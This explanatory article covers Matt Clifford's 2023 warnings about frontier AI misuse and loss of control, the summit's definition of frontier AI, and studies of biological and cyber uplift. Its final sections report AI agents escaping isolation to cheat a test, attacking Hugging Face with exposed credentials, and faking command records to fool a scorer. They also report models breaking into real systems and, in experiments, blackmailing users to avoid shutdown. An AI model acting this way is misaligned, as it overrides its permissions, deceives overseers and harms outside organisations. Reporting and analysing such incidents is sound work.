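# Matt Clifford on frontier AI risk: misuse and loss of control

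## Clifford's role in 2023 and the meaning of "frontier AI"

Matt Clifford is a British technology investor who represented the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, in preparations for the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit dealt mainly with "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, and with two ways these models might do great harm. The first was misuse, in which people use an AI system to attack others, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The second was loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or correct AI systems, because they have handed decisions over or because the systems act to reduce human control.

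Clifford set out his views on these risks that year mainly in a television interview in June, an article in the autumn and a hearing before MPs on 8 November. He did not hold the same job each time, and the government's papers for the summit, also published that autumn, were not his personal statements, so the dates and job titles matter.

### Posts and dates

Clifford has a background in business, not AI research. In 2011 he co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that finds would-be founders and invests in the companies they start. It raised £130 million in 2022, according to UKTN's *DSIT appoints Entrepreneur First chief to lead AI safety summit* (2023). He also chaired ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds research on the government's behalf. In the spring of 2023 he became an adviser on the government's new AI taskforce, and he held that role when he gave the June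 interview. The taskforce later grew into the AI Safety Institute (the AI Security Institute since 2025).

On 10 August, the government appointed Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, as the Prime Minister's two representatives for the AI Safety Summit. They were to rally "leading AI nations, companies and experts", according to the announcement, *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*. Clifford's summit role was separate from his position as chair of ARIA, according to a note at the end of the announcement.

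| Date in 2023 | Event | Clifford's position |
|---|---|---|
| June | Television interview; Sunak pledges to hold a summit | Adviser on the AI taskforce |
| 10 August | Government names its two summit representatives | Representative, with Black |
| September | Talks begin with other countries and AI companies | Representative |
| 2 October | Public question-and-answer session on X | Representative |
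| October | Government publishes its discussion paper on frontier AI | Representative; the paper is not his own statement |
| 1–2 November | Summit at Bletchley Park | Representative |
| 8 November | Evidence to MPs | Representative, in his last week |
| 10 November | Last day in the post | |

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) shows that Clifford's role was temporary. When the MP Dawn Butler asked him why he was not going on to the AI Safety Institute, he answered that he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders". He also told the committee that his expertise in AI, such as it was, came from helping entrepreneurs build companies.

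Clifford was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities from January to July 2025. His job at the AI company Anthropic became public on 2 September 2026. Four days later, amid a dispute over conflicts of interest, he decided to give up the ARIA chair, though the science minister Chris McDonald (2026) agreed he could stay until 6 November.

### The summit's definition and its diagram

The UK government's official introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that meet two criteria.

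The first is generality, meaning that a frontier model has to be able to "perform a wide variety of tasks". ChatGPT meets this requirement because it can translate a letter, write computer code and summarise a report, but a chess program does not, however well it plays.

The second test is whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". An old chatbot may be general and still fail this test. The standard depends on what other models can do, not on a fixed amount of computing power or an exam score.

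The UK government's October 2023 discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, uses the same definition and gives as examples the large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The paper's diagram of the summit's scope includes frontier AI and also narrow AI, meaning AI for one kind of task, where it has dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. The diagram excludes low-risk narrow systems and "sub-frontier foundation models". A foundation model learns from broad data, and developers can adapt it to many uses, so this last group consists of general models that the leading models have surpassed.

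The diagram therefore sorts narrow systems by how dangerous they are and general models by how capable they are, using capability as a proxy for danger. This is a sensible guess when nobody knows what the newest model can do, but it may be wrong.

The discussion paper covers less than the diagram. It leaves out AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and the image generator DALL·E 3, because they "cannot perform as wide a variety of tasks". The UK government's introduction to the summit was less strict, and said that in a few cases very specific narrow systems might cause serious harm. It considered them because nobody could be sure how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be, and because general models might come to use narrow ones as tools. But it offered no test for when a narrow system is dangerous enough to count. The paper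 excluded AlphaFold and the summit's scope included a dangerous bioengineering model, but it is hard to say which of the many biology tools between the two were in scope.

### A line that moves

In October 2023, GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, easily met the definition because it was one of the models that set the standard. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that OpenAI had finished it in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million. He said he expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times that investment.

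Successors on that scale inevitably pushed GPT-4 out of the category. As of December 2026, the frontier models are the newest in the GPT, Claude and Gemini lines (Gemini is Google's successor to Bard). GPT-4 is now a sub-frontier foundation model, so a summit with the 2023 rules would not discuss it.

The government evidently meant "today's" in the summit's definition to move with time, since it promised in its introduction to work on identifying where the frontier was and where it might go next. If the word meant only October 2023, GPT-4 would still qualify, and so would every cheap model that has since caught up with it. Later writers have mostly treated the frontier as moving too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. In a change from 2023, its boundary depends partly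 on the tools and permissions that people give a model, so the same model might sit nearer the frontier once it can run software and act on its own. The report also includes leading models in specialised fields, which the summit's definition would mostly exclude.

### Where the term came from

In its introduction to the summit, the government acknowledges that its definition draws on "existing definitions used by various civil society and corporate actors". Two likely sources date from July 2023.

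*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a system of rules for "frontier AI" models. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies; of the six lead authors, two worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. The paper defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model "that could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples of such capabilities included enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception, which are close to the two risks later chosen for the summit.

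The word "could" lets the July paper's definition cover a model before anyone has shown it to be dangerous, so that developers take precautions before its capabilities are established. According to the paper, models already in use did not appear to have capabilities this severe, but it would be prudent to assume the next generation might. GPT-4 was therefore a doubtful case under that definition. It clearly qualified under the summit's definition in October, which did not require any change in the model.

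Anderljung and colleagues also left out narrow models, even dangerous ones. They reasoned that someone who builds a system to search for toxic compounds intends the harm, or at least foresees it, and that more targeted laws are better suited to such cases. The summit did include a few of these systems. Anderljung and colleagues also avoided the phrase "general-purpose AI" because the European Union's AI Act was already using it for a wider class of systems.

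The second source is the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in the same month. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as large-scale models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The summit's wording is almost the same, except that the government wrote "match or exceed". No existing model can exceed the most advanced existing models, so the companies' version, taken literally, covered only models that nobody had built yet. By adding "match", the government also included models that people were already using.

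The Frontier Model Forum has since had to turn the idea into a working rule, because it uses the definition to decide who may join. According to its *Our mission*, a general-purpose model now counts as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A new model that came second to one a rival had released a few months earlier would fall short on a strict reading of the summit's definition, but it would qualify under the Forum's rule if it beat every model that had been in wide use for at least a year. The Forum deliberately chose the broader rule to include more organisations that could contribute to its work.

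### Objections to the term

Some critics dislike where the term came from. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the concept, quotes Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the summit, complaining that the government had let the AI industry set the terms. Stilgoe was reacting to the summit's agenda, but the Forum's text shows that his complaint has some merit when applied to the wording too. When the government calls a company "frontier", the company also gets some credit for being ahead, along with the suspicion.

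Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, went further and argued for rejecting "so-called" frontier AI altogether. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists a reading in which the term is just hype, because it diverts attention from actual harms to hypothetical doomsday scenarios. The complaint that the summit neglected present harms is similar.

Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he did not accept the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the rules meant to restrain it. He argued that "if you are building something unusually powerful you should face unusual scrutiny". He was defending the summit's approach more than the term "frontier AI", but on this view the label identifies the few very large companies that should carry the burden of safety testing, and leaves small firms alone. This is a decent answer, but the burden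 was light because the companies' agreement to let governments test new models before release was voluntary. Clifford conceded to Butler that in theory they could walk away from it the next day. His firm invests in start-ups, so the arrangement also suits him, though that does not make it wrong.

A different complaint is that the term is too vague. Anderljung and colleagues thought their own definition was too imprecise for use in regulation. Some readers who commented on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) were confused by the overlap between frontier AI, foundation models and artificial general intelligence, though others liked the finer distinctions. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, finds that people often use such labels interchangeably. This is a bigger problem in a statute than in conversation,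 because the statute's definition decides who has to comply.

The same review contains what is probably the best argument for a relative definition, one that changes as models improve. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers kept getting faster, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade. A relative definition doesn't need such revisions. Its drawback is that a company cannot be sure in advance whether its next model will count, since that depends on what its rivals release in the meantime. This uncertainty would matter a lot for a licensing law, though it hardly mattered for a two-day summit. That helps explain why Anderljung and colleagues suggested a very large amount of training compute as a first, rough way of finding the relevant models.

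*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends "frontier AI" as very helpful for work on the most advanced models at a given moment, but adds that AI governance should not stop at those models. This caveat is a stronger objection to the summit's definition than the charge of vagueness. A model that can help someone make a weapon keeps that ability when a better model comes out, and it probably becomes cheaper and easier to obtain. Yet on the diagram it moves out of scope.

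A possible reply comes from Clifford's remark to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he hoped the testing agreement would in time cover anyone building so close to the frontier that their systems' capabilities "are unknown at the time of training". On this account, the frontier deserves special attention because people know least about the models there, whereas they have at least had the chance to examine older ones. That justifies testing new models first, but it is a much weaker reason for leaving older ones out, particularly when a developer has published a model for anyone to download and cannot take it back.

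Clifford told the MPs that the definition of frontier AI had been "a contentious issue before we started the process". He considered the Bletchley declaration, which all 28 countries at the summit signed, the first shared statement on the definition. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit used nearly the same one. Agreement has not spread much beyond such documents, and in November 2026 *A Frugal AI Framework for India* reported that the term still had no single agreed definition.

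## The June 2023 television interview: bioweapons, cyberattacks and a two-year forecast

Clifford's best-known remarks on AI risk come from an interview on TalkTV, a British news channel, on Monday 5 June 2023. He was then an adviser on the government's AI taskforce, and Sunak was about to fly to Washington, where he hoped to talk to President Biden about AI. By the next morning, news outlets were wrongly reporting that Clifford had said humanity had two years left, though one of his remarks about the next two years was alarming.

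### Four claims in one interview

Tom Newton Dunn interviewed Clifford, according to Mugglehead's *AI may outsmart people within two years, predicts U.K. government advisor*, and they discussed an open letter from the week before. The letter's single sentence, given in full in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

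The PA news agency wrote the most useful account of Clifford's answers, and many outlets ran it almost unchanged. LBC's *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) went up at 23:14 the same night. The longer version in The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* contains four separate claims:

1. People could already misuse AI. They could use it "today to create new recipes for bio weapons", or to launch large cyberattacks.
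2. Such threats could soon become far deadlier. They "could kill many humans – not all humans", judging by "where we would expect models to be in two years' time".
3. AI might surpass human intelligence. Two years was at the "bullish end of the spectrum" for this, meaning that only people who expected very fast progress would predict it.
4. The letter's existential risk was about what happens "once we effectively create a new species", one more intelligent than people.

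Clifford's claims about weapons concern misuse, because people would be doing the killing, while his remarks about a more intelligent species concern loss of control. He used "two years" for both, and The National quotes a third use. He said that if nobody started thinking about regulation and safety now, the world would in two years have "systems that are very powerful indeed". That last prediction was a safe one, but he had now given the same period for three different claims, and a headline writer could easily confuse them.

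Clifford also wanted global regulation, and thought AI could help cure diseases and cut carbon emissions. When Newton Dunn asked what kept him up at night, Clifford said, according to Mugglehead, that the people building the most capable systems "freely admit" that they don't understand exactly why the systems behave as they do.

### How the headlines merged them

PA's own headline was fairly accurate because it described the technology as helping to produce weapons. The Independent's headline, *AI could ‘kill many humans’ within two years, warns Sunak adviser*, left out the weapons. The quotation and the two-year timeframe both came from Clifford, but the headline also omitted the people who would carry out the attacks, so a reader could easily picture the AI doing the killing by itself. McShane (2023), in *AI could become powerful enough to create weapons and ‘kill many humans’*, kept the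 weapons but used the same deadline.

Others went further. The programme notes for Global Player's *The Prime Minister's adviser says AI could 'kill many humans'* placed both AI overtaking human intelligence and AI killing many people within two years. This combines the earliest date Clifford considered possible for superhuman AI with a separate forecast about weapons. RNA News' *AI could outwit humans in two years, says UK government adviser*, a repost of a newspaper story, made that earliest date the main news. It also reported Clifford as warning that people could already use AI to "launch bioweapons", although he had spoken of recipes for them.

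On the Tuesday, Paul Scully, the technology minister, told an industry conference that people who talked only about a "Terminator-style scenario" would miss the good that AI was already doing. That is fair as a general point, but it doesn't address what Clifford had said about the next two years, which was mostly about people with weapons.

### The correction

Clifford objected on Twitter to a headline in The Times, "Two years to save the world, says AI adviser", which he said "doesn't reflect my view". Mowshowitz (2023) quotes the thread in *AI #15*, a weekly newsletter on AI. Clifford then repeated his answer on superhuman AI more fully than PA had reported it. He said that no one knew when AI would be smarter than people, that experts' predictions varied widely, and that two years was the earliest end of the range, "the closest moment".

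Clifford withdrew nothing he had said on air. He rejected the idea of a two-year countdown but kept the warning, adding that both short- and long-term risks "are real" and that it was right to work urgently on reducing them. The posts Mowshowitz quotes do not mention the claim that models could help kill many people within two years.

The IET, a professional body for engineers, reported the correction more broadly, saying Clifford had disowned the headlines about AI killing many humans within two years. He may well have disliked those too, but the quoted posts are about The Times and about when AI might outsmart people, so they are not a retraction of his forecast about deadly misuse.

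### "Zero" or "not zero"

The reports also differ on one of Clifford's answers. Newton Dunn asked him for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Verdict, a technology news site, reported that Clifford believed there was a "zero" chance. The Irish Times, The Independent and McShane all quote him as saying "I think it is not zero".

These three reports all draw on the agency's copy, so they count as one source. Even so, Verdict almost certainly got it wrong. PA quoted a whole sentence where Verdict quoted a single word, and a careless writer is more likely to drop a "not" than an agency is to invent one. PA's version also fits better with everything else Clifford said. He would hardly have insisted that the long-term risks were real, in a thread that Verdict itself quoted, if he had thought the chance was zero.

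"Not zero" is still a weak claim, because it is true of a one-in-a-million chance as well as a one-in-three chance. Clifford did not give a number and went straight back to biological and cyber weapons.

### The claim about 2023

Some of this can be checked by measuring uplift, the extra ability that an AI system gives an attacker beyond existing tools such as web search. A chatbot that repeats textbook material provides very little uplift.

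By this measure, the claim about "today" was too strong, at least for biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, describes two early tests. OpenAI gave 100 people tasks related to creating a biological threat and found that GPT-4, the leading model at the time of the interview, improved their accuracy at most mildly compared with using the internet alone. The difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it. The think tank RAND compared attack plans written with and without a language model and found no significant difference in how viable they were.

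Clifford's sentence was perhaps literally true, since a model could write something that looked like a recipe. He did not say that the recipe would work or that it would be better than what a determined person could find online, though viewers would surely have assumed both. By November he was telling MPs that current models posed relatively low risk, which is closer to the evidence.

### Biology after two years

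The two years ended on 5 June 2025. Nobody is known to have killed anyone with a biological weapon made with AI's help, by then or since. Clifford said that models could make such attacks possible, not that somebody would carry one out, so his forecast has to be judged by what the models can do.

AI models had become very good at written tests. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates them, notes that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. The risk of misuse depends on whether an untrained person can use this knowledge, and two studies of this question with models from about mid-2025 had rather different results.

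*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems done entirely at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with several leading models and the rest had only the internet, though ten switched between the two from task to task. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also taken four of the tests, without AI and with 15 to 30 minutes a question, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

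Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It began on 26 June 2025, three weeks after Clifford's two-year forecast period ended, so it comes close to testing the models he was forecasting. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

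Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to rate its help lower, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

AI may still have made a difference. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the group without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Because there were so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance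 of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

The two studies can both be right. A model can explain a procedure well to someone who still can't carry it out, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* draws a similar distinction between digital analysis and physical work. The laboratory trial was in some ways easier than a real attack, which would also require obtaining materials, equipping a laboratory and joining the separate steps together. But it may also have understated how much AI can help, because nearly all the participants were beginners. People with some university training in biology may gain more from AI because they ask better questions and can tell when an answer is wrong.

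Molecular cloning, which involves assembling and copying pieces of DNA, was one of the tasks that most of the novices failed. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5 had made a cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. This was legitimate research, not evidence of harm, but it is a reason not to treat the novices' results as the limit of what models can do when trained people use them.

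### Why developers added safeguards

The strongest support for Clifford's forecast probably comes from the AI companies' own decisions. Anthropic, which Clifford later joined, ran small trials before releasing new models. According to Zhang and colleagues, these showed notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, which was one reason the company put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. It released that model in May 2025, two weeks before Clifford's two-year forecast period ended.

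The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by independent experts, covers these decisions by Anthropic and other developers. In its summary of the report, the security company SOCRadar notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

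A company can take that precaution without having measured any real danger. It also roughly matches Clifford's claim that by about this time models could be dangerous in the wrong hands. It is doubtful that the safeguards do much. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could be used for both research and weapons.

Later tests have not settled the matter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either Beam, a new model, or a rival called Kimi K3. Beam's developers concluded that neither model offered material uplift, but acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant and that one participant was a significant outlier. A trial this small could easily miss a real effect, so their conclusion is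 stronger than their evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* is more cautious, according to a summary on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. It finds that AI can lower some of the barriers, but that it remains very uncertain how much this adds to real-world risk.

### Cyberattacks

People are undoubtedly misusing AI for cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations, though this does not show how much damage they would have done without it. As evidence of capability, the report also cites a competition in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

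Clifford had said that people could already use AI to launch large-scale attacks, which suggests that AI would carry out most of the attack. Even in February 2026 this was only partly true. According to TechInformed's report on the same survey, AI could help pick targets, find weaknesses and write malicious code, but could not reliably carry out a long attack without people. Agents lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. That finding was soon outdated, because by the summer AI agents were breaking into outside companies' systems during tests.

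None of this comes close to killing "many humans". A cyberattack on that scale would presumably have to disable something like hospitals or a power grid, and better tools for finding software flaws are not by themselves evidence that anyone can do that. Defenders can also use these tools to find and repair flaws first. Inside Privacy points out that a rule that stops attackers from using a model may therefore slow down defenders too. Bengio and colleagues could not say which side would gain more.

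## The October 2023 documents: what the government meant by misuse and loss of control

In the autumn of 2023 the government set out its own account of the dangers Clifford had discussed on television. Its introduction to the summit, first published on 25 September, named misuse and loss of control as the risks the summit would focus on. Under misuse, it listed biological and cyber attacks, the development of dangerous technologies, and interference with critical systems, and warned that these could kill people.

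The government described loss of control in one vague line, as risks from advanced systems that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions", without saying what might go wrong. It left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to domestic policy and to international work already under way, because it did not want the summit to duplicate that work.

### The status of the discussion paper

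The discussion paper, published on 25 October, a week before the summit, gave a fuller explanation. It carries a note that it "does not represent government policy". Eight outside experts reviewed it, including Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement in May, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic about such warnings. But they only commented on the paper, and the acknowledgements state that it does not represent their views. No known source names Clifford as an author. It is therefore a mistake to quote the paper as Clifford's opinion, or even as the government's settled one.

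The discussion paper "focuses on evidence for risks", so it is not a balanced estimate of how dangerous AI is. It describes the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would permanently deny people its benefits, which is an odd choice given that the paper also discusses biological weapons.

### Misuse

The paper's broadest claim about misuse is that frontier AI will "almost certainly" keep lowering the barriers for less sophisticated attackers, but its specific claims are more cautious.

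On biology, models could already give scientific advice tailored to the user, help to design and troubleshoot experiments and, when connected to laboratory robots, direct the experiments themselves. They could also operate specialised tools such as AlphaFold2 and make them easier to use. The paper thus brings back, as tools, some of the narrow systems that it leaves out of its scope. But experts disagreed about the size of the danger, the effect of current systems was "still limited", and new laboratory work remained hard. Nobody knew whether a model helped more than web search did, because studies had not yet made that comparison. (Researchers have since made it, and novices with a model did much better on computer-based problems but not clearly better in a laboratory.)

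So the biological warning was a forecast about the next few models. The summit's roundtable on misuse, chaired by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, was less careful. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries agreed with the chairs, participants concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents already made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out attacks, including designing biological or chemical weapons. The summary gives no evidence for this, and a week earlier the discussion paper had treated the biological part as an open question. Like the paper, the summaries were not UK policy.

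The paper had more evidence on cyberattacks. AI was saving skilled attackers time, for example by helping them create viruses that change to avoid detection. Users of hacking forums claimed that ChatGPT helped them recreate malware in other programming languages. Criminals were also using AI to imitate the voices of people their victims trusted and to write convincing phishing messages. Models at the time still gave attackers only limited help, because they often made things up.

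The paper predicted larger and faster attacks but did not predict whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Defenders could use the same tools but might fall behind at first, because automatically finding and repairing software flaws might require much more capable models than existed in 2023.

The misuse chapter also covers deliberate disinformation, although the summit introduction had listed misinformation among the harms for other forums to handle. The boundary between misuse and societal harm was not quite consistent across the government's documents.

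### Loss of control by handing over decisions

The discussion paper describes two routes to loss of control. In the first, people hand over important decisions to AI systems and find it increasingly hard to take them back. In the second, AI systems actively seek influence, which is easier when people already depend on them because they have less influence left to gain.

The argument about handing over decisions starts with misaligned systems that organisations already use, such as recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. Organisations keep using them because they are cheaper than people or often at least as good. As AI improves, competition gives firms more reason to rely on it, and many users overestimate how reliable it is. Once production depends on AI, taking back control becomes expensive, and removing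 the systems may be risky because of changes they have made. Society could then drift away from its long-term interests without any developer intending it. People might see the problem and still be unable to stop it, as with climate change.

An advantage of this account is that it doesn't depend on an AI system wanting anything, but its examples are weak. Most are narrow systems, not frontier AI. An algorithm that misdiagnoses patients may simply be inaccurate, and a hospital can stop using it. The argument most needs evidence that bad software could become software nobody can remove, but for this the paper mainly offers the comparison with climate change.

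### Loss of control by systems that seek influence

According to the paper, an AI system could actively reduce human control only if it had both the disposition to take actions that would do so and the capabilities to succeed "in the face of countermeasures".

The disposition could come from a person. A terrorist, or someone who believes that AI should succeed humanity, might give a system a harmful objective or an instruction to preserve itself. In that case misuse leads to loss of control, and the summit's two categories overlap. The disposition could also come from an unintended goal, and here the argument has four steps:

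1. Nobody knows how to ensure that an AI system does not pursue unintended goals, and researchers have seen many examples of such behaviour in the laboratory.
2. Many possible unintended goals would be easier to achieve with less human control.
3. Future systems may consistently take actions that advance their goals.
4. Such a system might therefore act to reduce human control although nobody told it to.

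The third step was the most speculative in 2023, when AI agents often got stuck in loops. Researchers disagreed about the whole argument. Some thought AI development was heading this way by default, while others doubted that anyone could judge such scenarios.

The paper cites early signs of capabilities in manipulation, cyber offence and autonomous replication. Users quickly came to trust a companion chatbot based on GPT-3, and one claimed to be "happily retired from human relationships". In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model that favoured one view, and afterwards they agreed with that view considerably more often. Cyber offence could give a system access to money, computers and infrastructure. Autonomous replication is the ability of a system to copy itself and keep running without help. No system could yet do this, though agents could perform some of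 the tasks involved.

None of this was enough to pose a significant risk at the time. A catastrophe would also require AI to have some control over systems such as military or financial ones. The paper called this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) drew on more than 50 experts and stated the conditions more strictly. To threaten humanity's existence, AI systems would have to outpace the measures against them, gain control over critical systems and be able to avoid being switched off. Many experts thought this highly unlikely, but there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat. That standard is easy to meet, because it is hard to rule out anything about systems that don't exist yet.

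The summary of the roundtable on loss of control, which the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo chaired, contains the same sentence almost word for word, so the roundtable's conclusion is not independent support for the annex. The summary omits that many experts saw the threat as highly unlikely, and says instead that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build systems that substantially evade human control. It describes the systems of 2023 as "relatively easily controlled", because they needed human prompting, generally failed to plan towards a goal and could do little in the real world. Even so, the UK government recorded that tighter restrictions on some frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", might be suitable, whereas the discussion paper had only called for more research.

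### What Clifford wrote

Clifford's own writing that autumn was mostly about misuse. A few days before the summit, he warned in *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, an article for the political magazine The House, that unsafe AI could put "enormous destructive power in the hands of bad actors" by helping them to design and use biological and cyber weapons. He supported this by quoting Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had told the US Senate that the systems expected in 2024 could be misused on a large scale. Clifford relied on the head of an AI company for this warning, although his article also argued against letting such companies "mark their own homework".

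The article does not mention loss of control, so nobody can cite it as a warning about AI escaping human control. Clifford had probably not dropped the idea, since in June he had talked about AI as a new species more intelligent than people, and a short article for politicians may only have room for one danger.

Clifford named both risks in *What does the future of AI look like?*, a question-and-answer piece published on a government website the week after the summit. For misuse, he now gave the example of cyberattacks but not biological weapons. The second risk was that advanced systems could "act in ways that are not aligned with our values and intentions".

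This description is much broader than loss of control. A chatbot that invents a court case is acting against its developer's intentions, but its users can correct it or switch it off. The description is of misalignment, which is a possible cause of losing control, and it doesn't cover people handing over decisions. The wording closely follows the summit introduction, and Clifford wrote "we" throughout, so the piece is best read as the government's position in the words of its representative.

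### The disposition requirement in 2026

By July 2026, the roundtable's three reasons for calling AI systems easy to control all looked weak. That month OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a "flag" as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They used login credentials they found exposed on the internet, uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's servers disclose files, and were soon running their own code on those servers.

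The agents' written reasoning suggests that most of them were looking for clues about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. An analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour found this motive in 97, although AI classified their motives and METR had no time to check the results closely. The agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway.

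This is good evidence for the first three steps of the paper's argument. The agents had an unintended goal, to pass the test by any means, and breaking through human restrictions helped them achieve it. They also kept pursuing it for days.

The break-in is much weaker evidence that AI systems seek power for its own sake. In a progress report dated June 2026, METR had found that agents with hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, but it knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The break-in mostly fits that pattern. Two-thirds of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in getting credentials or shared infrastructure, but it seems this was mainly to help with the cheating. The agents also showed little self-preservation. Several risked or ended their own runs to get information for the others, sometimes under pressure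 from them.

The agents also tampered with records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The cases that METR found were small tests, meant to fool an automated scorer that the agents wrongly believed would read the transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026), adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, which is somewhat reassuring about their motives. But the discussion paper's disposition requirement concerns actions that would reduce human control, and false records do that whoever they are meant to fool. These agents therefore met the requirement, as the paper words it, in a narrow form.

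Anthropic's incidents are less direct evidence about disposition. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. It later added a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The models were therefore largely doing what people had asked them to do, but to the wrong targets.

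One of the models scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised a company's application. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), it then recognised that it was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise and stopped its attack. That is evidence that the model was not disposed to escape control, although it should have stopped much sooner.

The misconfiguration is only part of the explanation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its operational security, but also motivated reasoning by the models and their willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow task. It also described a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain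 that case.

The most direct evidence that models are disposed to resist control still comes from experiments. Anthropic has reported scenarios in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, but stresses that these are not real-world incidents. METR gave little weight to such demonstrations.

### The capability requirement in 2026

In 2023 there were only early signs that AI systems were capable of cyber offence, but the break-ins leave little doubt that they are. It is less clear whether AI systems can succeed against countermeasures.

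OpenAI had taken countermeasures before the attack. In late June an agent gained administrator access to the package store, and on 4 July the agents' heavy use of the store caused an outage. The company paused some evaluations, worked on the weakness and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which wiped the messages. It restarted experiments on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating through the store again.

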